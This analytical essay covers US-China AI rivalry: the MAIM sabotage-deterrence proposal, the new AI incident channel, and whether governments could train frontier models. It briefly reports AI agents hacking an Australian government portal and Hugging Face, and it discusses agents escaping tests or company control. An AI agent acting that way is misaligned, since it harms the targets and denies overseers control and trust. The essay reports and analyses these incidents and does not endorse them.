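The main worry in "Superintelligence Strategy" is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one. According to the paper, officials who feared losing the race might accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control. By comparison, Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

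In their example, such a conflict could start with espionage and escalate to covert sabotage. Hackers might spoil a training run or make chips fail more often, and the victim might not suspect an attack because training runs are unpredictable. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply would come next, then physical strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

To use these methods sensibly, a state would have to find the project, work out whether it was a bid for dominance or a service for ordinary customers, and judge how close it was to finishing. Afterwards, the state would have to judge whether the sabotage had worked. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the spying easy, and write that one unknown flaw in the office software Slack or in an iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies. Reports by Brianna Rosen and the Financial Times about security at OpenAI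 and Anthropic make that plausible for American companies, but American spies may find Chinese laboratories harder to watch.

A determined state might try to put its data centres out of reach by building them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and rivals could attack during construction. This is a good answer as long as frontier training needs a few enormous sites, but it would be much weaker if developers could spread the work over many smaller ones.

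Deciding when to act is harder. A nuclear attack is obvious, but AI research could become automated gradually, with no clear moment when AI begins to improve itself. Two governments could look at the same project and disagree about whether it had crossed the line. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance how they would escalate and to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. They compare these inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed aircraft fly over their territory. They also suggest using AI inspectors that would report only whether a site complied, so that its secrets stay protected.

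Sabotage could also start a war. One proposal for reducing this risk is to rely on cyberattacks and build data centres far from cities. But an attack that looks like bad luck doesn't deter anyone, because the victim doesn't know a rival was responsible. If the attack is clearly a warning from a rival, the victim has a reason to retaliate. Tampering with a model could also cause the accident it was meant to prevent, if it damaged the model's safeguards more than its abilities. Attacking power or cooling instead could reduce that risk.

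The main alternative is an agreed pause. Hendrycks and colleagues reject it because armed forces want the very abilities that would trigger the pause, and because nobody could check whether the other side was complying. Their own system needs much of the same checking. A treaty would look more practical if inspectors could reliably tell a dangerous project from a harmless one, and without that ability states would have to guess when deciding whether to sabotage a project. The main disagreement is over whether governments would keep a promise without the threat of force.

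"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, says the AI superpowers already deter each other from seeking AI dominance through the threat of sabotage. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's frontier model since then. Deterrence may be working, the sabotage may have stayed secret, or nobody may have tried. But American companies have kept openly training stronger models, so the threat has not visibly restrained them. On 22 November 2026, Wang wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, VOA reports.

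### The incident channel

The two governments have started talking about both fears. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Bessent announced a planned protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, according to The Cipher Brief. In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

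The American and Chinese accounts of the agreement differ mainly in vocabulary. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and said the leaders had agreed to use the new term. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the same dialogue and channel but calls the subject artificial intelligence. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said of the term only that it respected the American wording.

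According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who lead the two countries' trade talks, would set up the AI dialogue as part of those talks and had already held a first session. Trade negotiators meet often and have the attention of both leaders. But a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks too, and neither man runs an intelligence service or an AI laboratory.

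On 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the two sides would exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. Within a week, Washington had proposed sharing testing practices, which addresses the fear that China will lose control of advanced AI, and tightened chip controls, which address the fear that China will succeed in developing it.

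The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced no major announcement on AI. The Chinese account includes Xi's appeal for coordination but does not mention the channel. The American government had not published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That would be the most concrete result so far, but according to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains it. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

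Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow such talks. That fits the race model, in which a larger lead leaves more room for safety. Chan still considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

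A channel between the two governments could be useful even without a treaty. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. But the governments have not publicly said what counts as an AI incident. The investor Stephen Wu asks in The Straits Times whether the term covers a stolen model or a hack carried out with AI, and who will answer on each side. A definition limited to accidents would exclude theft and espionage, but neither side would report those anyway.

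OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into an Australian government data portal. Australia, an American ally, could easily accept that this was an accident. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche called a hotline "a step in the right direction" but pointed out that neither Beijing nor Washington has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

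A denial alone would not convince China that an AI agent found in its networks had escaped from an American company. The NSA reportedly uses Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and Washington would deny responsibility whether the NSA had sent the agent or a company had lost control of it. Chinese hackers who were caught could also blame an escaped agent. The agent's records would be more convincing, especially if they showed the test it had escaped from, but they would also reveal a company's secrets and perhaps unpatched vulnerabilities. The two governments could agree in advance which records to hand over and who would check them.

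The channel also depends on companies noticing their own accidents. OpenAI did not connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents until nine days after the attack began. If the target had been a Chinese power company, an American official who took Beijing's call in the first week could truthfully have denied knowing about it, and Beijing would have had good reason not to believe him.

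## Could a government build its own frontier model?

A government with its own frontier model would not have to accept a supplier's terms, or wait for a company to notice that its AI agents had escaped. No government is publicly known to have trained one. Unit 8200's model for Arabic dialects was a much smaller project. Published figures suggest that the United States could afford to train a frontier model, but would struggle to hire the staff and keep up with the companies afterwards.

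### Compute

Governments used to own the most powerful machines for AI. In January 2019 the leader was Summit, at the US Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which used data on about 500 such machines, found that companies' share of total performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the public share fell below 20 per cent. The leading company machines became 2.7 times as powerful each year and the leading public ones 1.9 times. At those rates, the companies' advantage doubles about every two years.

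That dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Newer figures count the chips each owner has acquired. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The other 29 per cent includes smaller companies and Elon Musk's xAI, so governments owned less than that.

Electrical power gives a rough idea of the size of single sites:

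| Site | Who runs it | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Summit, 2019 | US Energy Department | 13 MW |
| El Capitan | US Energy Department | About 30 MW |
| Utah Data Center | NSA | About 65 MW |
| Colossus, March 2025 | xAI | About 300 MW |
| Colossus 2, September 2026 | xAI | About 946 MW |

The figure for Summit comes from Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*, the one for El Capitan from the Top500 list of supercomputers, and the one for Utah from James Bamford's 2012 article in Wired. Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation. Power is an imperfect measure, because newer chips do more work per watt and the Utah site was built mainly to store data. But Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* reports a similar gap in computing performance. In May 2025 El Capitan, the largest known public machine, had less than a quarter of the performance of Colossus.

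The compute totals for companies and governments call for some caution, because companies use much of their compute to answer customers' questions and governments do not disclose their classified machines. Epoch AI also thinks most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier companies.

### Money, and the price of one training run

Congress gave the American intelligence agencies $106.3 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, according to totals published by ODNI and the Pentagon. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest nearly seven times as much in 2026, about $725 billion according to Tom's Hardware. But the agencies spend their money on satellites, salaries and operations abroad, while the companies are building data centres for millions of customers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. The ratio is therefore weak evidence about whether a government could pay for one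 model.

A better comparison sets the cost of a single training run against the intelligence budget. Nobody publishes the cost of the newest runs, but the cost of the machines allows an estimate:

1. Colossus had about $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 megawatts, according to Pilz and colleagues. That is $23 million per megawatt.
2. At the same price, a site of 946 megawatts would hold about $22 billion of hardware.
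3. If the hardware lasts four years and one run occupies all of it for 100 days, the run uses up $1.5 billion of its value.
4. Electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour adds about $0.2 billion.

The training run would cost about $1.7 billion, or 1.6 per cent of the intelligence budget. This estimate rests on assumptions about the hardware's lifetime, the length of the run and the price of electricity. A 60-day run on hardware that lasts five years would cost 0.8 per cent of the budget, and a 150-day run on hardware that lasts three years would cost 3 per cent.

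This is the price if the government can rent the machine. Buying the hardware would take a fifth of one year's budget, not counting the buildings. Developers also run many experiments before the final run. If those took three times as much compute as the run itself, the total would approach $7 billion, which is still affordable. The $9 billion that the intelligence agencies requested for chips would buy about two-fifths of the hardware at such a site.

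Staying at the frontier would cost a government more than reaching it once. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continues, a government site that is designed to match today's record and takes two years to build will have about a tenth of the record capacity when it opens.

### Staff

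Ordinary federal salaries are capped just below $200,000 a year. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A government could afford to match that for a project of 1,000 people. It would cost $1.5 billion a year, about as much as the training run. The obstacle is the civil service's pay rules, which a government can work around. For example, contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories and can pay more than a government agency can.

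Security clearances also take time. In late 2024 the Pentagon's vetting agency needed about eight months to process the fastest 90 per cent of its Top Secret cases. If the best models' time horizon (the length of task they can complete, measured by how long it takes a person) doubles every four months, it quadruples while a new recruit waits. Clearances are normally open only to US citizens, which rules out many of the people who build frontier models.

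There is no public count of how many AI researchers move between government and industry, but some moves are well known. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in 2024, a few months after he retired as director of the NSA. In the other direction, people from industry have often come part-time or on loan. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives, including some from Meta and OpenAI, part-time reserve officers. Half a dozen Anthropic engineers reportedly worked inside the NSA to adapt their company's model. These arrangements give the state expert advice, but training a frontier model requires a team to work full-time for years.

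### A national project for superintelligence

The most ambitious plan is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from the consultancy Gladstone AI. Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists about how a government-backed project could build an AI far more capable than people. They proposed a secure new data centre of about one gigawatt, and thought construction might have to begin within months.

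Harris and Harris's main argument is about security. Insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, which no public evidence has confirmed. If this is true, an American lead is worth little. They add that American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies but Chinese agencies can, so China may at times know more about OpenAI's progress than Washington does. That was more plausible in April 2025 than it is now, because a year later the NSA was using Mythos Preview within twelve days of its announcement.

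Companies have meanwhile built a data centre, Colossus 2, that is almost as large as the plan called for, at close to a gigawatt. But they prioritised speed, and Harris and Harris argue that nobody can add proper security afterwards. Many components come from China, and replacing those suppliers would take years.

The plan's need for secure staff conflicts with its need for expert staff. Harris and Harris write that a large fraction of researchers at American frontier companies are Chinese nationals, and that China uses family and financial ties to recruit sources. A project that excluded these researchers would be harder to spy on but would lose much of the expertise it was meant to bring together. The plan also includes operations to disrupt rivals' projects, which would give China a strong reason to sabotage this one.

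Harris and Harris discuss nationalising the laboratories and putting them under contract. Under nationalisation, the state would own the weights and employ the researchers. Under a contract, the companies could keep both, while the government supplied security and intelligence on threats.

### A defence laboratory that runs companies' models

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), by three researchers at Los Alamos, makes a more modest proposal. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories would build an "AI Factory for Defense Science", which would run large numbers of agents on government computers to look for new weapons and for weaknesses in American defences. The agents would use companies' frontier models, so the government would own the computing centre and the discoveries without having to train a model.

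They support this with a calculation about codebreaking. In a year, six experts, each paid $20,000 a month, might at best produce one promising new idea for factoring large numbers, at a cost of about $1 million. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, the agents are better value if each of their ideas is at least one three-millionth as likely to work as the experts' idea.

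The argument depends on being able to check results easily, which is possible in codebreaking and hacking but not in most intelligence analysis. The encryption discoveries that companies reported a year later make the proposal look sensible for codebreaking. Generous and colleagues have less support for their guess that adversaries may soon produce tens of thousands of military breakthroughs a week in this way, and they offer no example of an adversary doing so.

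### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department is already carrying out a third plan, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American science within ten years (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Officials have compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its projects do not include a general-purpose frontier model.

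The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes the latest large round, in which 12 projects receive about $13 million each. They include a simulation of a fusion device, methods for extracting rare earths and software for running particle accelerators. Some Genesis work is closer to national security. Burt's *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (2026) lists faster weapons design and the detection of biological threats among the mission's challenges.

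Its first dedicated machine, Lux, opened at Oak Ridge in November 2026. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* calculates from the published specifications that Lux has about 4,030 AMD chips and a peak speed of 20 exaflops (20 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) in the 8-bit arithmetic that AI often uses. That equals about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Colossus had 200,000 chips of that class by March 2025, or about twenty times Lux's computing power.

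AMD paid part of the cost of Lux and receives about half of the machine's hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*, which leaves the Genesis Mission with the other half. If Genesis used its half only for training, and the chips reached 30 per cent of their peak, it could carry out about 10²⁶ operations in a year, the size of training run at which California's SB 1047 would have applied. Colossus, as it was in March 2025, could have done the same work in nine days.

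The department has more machines on the way. Lux is one of two in its $1 billion deal with AMD, and the second, Discovery, is due in 2028 (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). The department's nuclear weapons agency plans two more at Los Alamos with Nvidia chips (NNSA, 2026). A planned centre with 100,000 chips at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois comes closest to a frontier company's scale. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July the laboratory was still asking companies how they might help to build it. The laboratory expects the first phase to need at least $6 billion of private money over 18 months. The European Union has a similar plan for five sites with at least 100,000 chips each, which it does intend for frontier models. There too, public money would cover only about a third of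 the capital cost, according to the think tank interface.

Companies are also contributing directly to Genesis. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports pledges from 11 partners, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. These are mostly credits and tools, which companies can value at their own list prices. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, but Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told FedScoop, "We are limited by funding." Both houses of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow Genesis work at most $467.8 million, about 2 per cent of the estimated cost of Colossus 2's hardware.

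MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that the teams typically own what they invent, while the government gets the right to use it.

| Plan | What the state would own | What companies would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Harris and Harris | The models and laboratories, if it nationalised them; less under a contract | Researchers, methods and existing models |
| Generous and colleagues | The computing centre and the discoveries | Frontier models and chips |
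| Genesis Mission | Laboratories, scientific data, some machines and the right to use inventions | Chips, models, credits and much of the money for new machines |

Nationalisation is the only one of the three plans that would end the government's dependence on the companies' models, because the government would take over the companies' work. It is also the only one that would need a new law or a very broad reading of existing powers.

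### Is there a secret model already?

A government might have trained a better model than any company's and kept it hidden. GCHQ managed to hide public-key encryption for 24 years, but that discovery took a few mathematicians and no special equipment. A frontier model is much harder to conceal, because a large programme to train one would leave several traces:

- Chips. Matching the Colossus of 2025 would take about 200,000 of them. Few companies make such chips, and their customers, rivals and investors follow their sales closely.
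- Power. A site like Colossus 2 uses as much electricity as nearly 800,000 households. It needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.
- Researchers. A few hundred specialists would have to leave their jobs or stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists no longer published on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably building a bomb.
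- Money. The hardware alone would be hard to fit into the intelligence budget without the knowledge of many officials and members of Congress.

No such trace of a secret American programme has become public, though nobody appears to have published a systematic search. The agencies' known behaviour also counts against one. The $9 billion request for chips reached the press within months. The agencies' reported chip shortage and the NSA's reliance on Mythos would be odd if they had a better model of their own. Generous and colleagues, who work on AI for national security, write that neither the national laboratories nor the rest of the defence establishment has the "scale of effort" to avoid a strategic surprise.

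All this evidence has weaknesses. The Los Alamos researchers want money for their own laboratory and might not know about an NSA programme. Officials might complain of a shortage to hide that they have plenty. Public data on chips have large gaps, and the Top500 list includes only machines whose owners choose to submit them.

The absence of traces is fairly good evidence against a huge secret programme, but it does not rule one out. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose such a programme had a 50 per cent chance of hiding its chips, and the same chance of hiding its power use and its researchers. If these chances were independent, it would hide all three one time in eight. Someone who had thought there was a 10 per cent chance of such a programme should then lower the estimate to about 1.4 per cent after finding no traces. But an agency that is good at hiding chips is probably good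 at hiding the rest too. If it could hide everything half the time, the estimate would fall only to about 5 per cent.

It is almost no evidence against a smaller one. An agency could take a company's weights and train them further on intercepted messages or its own hacking tools, which would need perhaps a few thousand chips in an existing building. Such a model could be better than any public one at a narrow task, and the NSA's reported work with Anthropic's engineers may have produced one. A company could also train a more capable model in its own data centre and share it only with the government, and the chips and staff would look like part of its ordinary business. In both cases the government would have a secret lead over the public and perhaps over rival states, but it would still depend on the company that trained the model.
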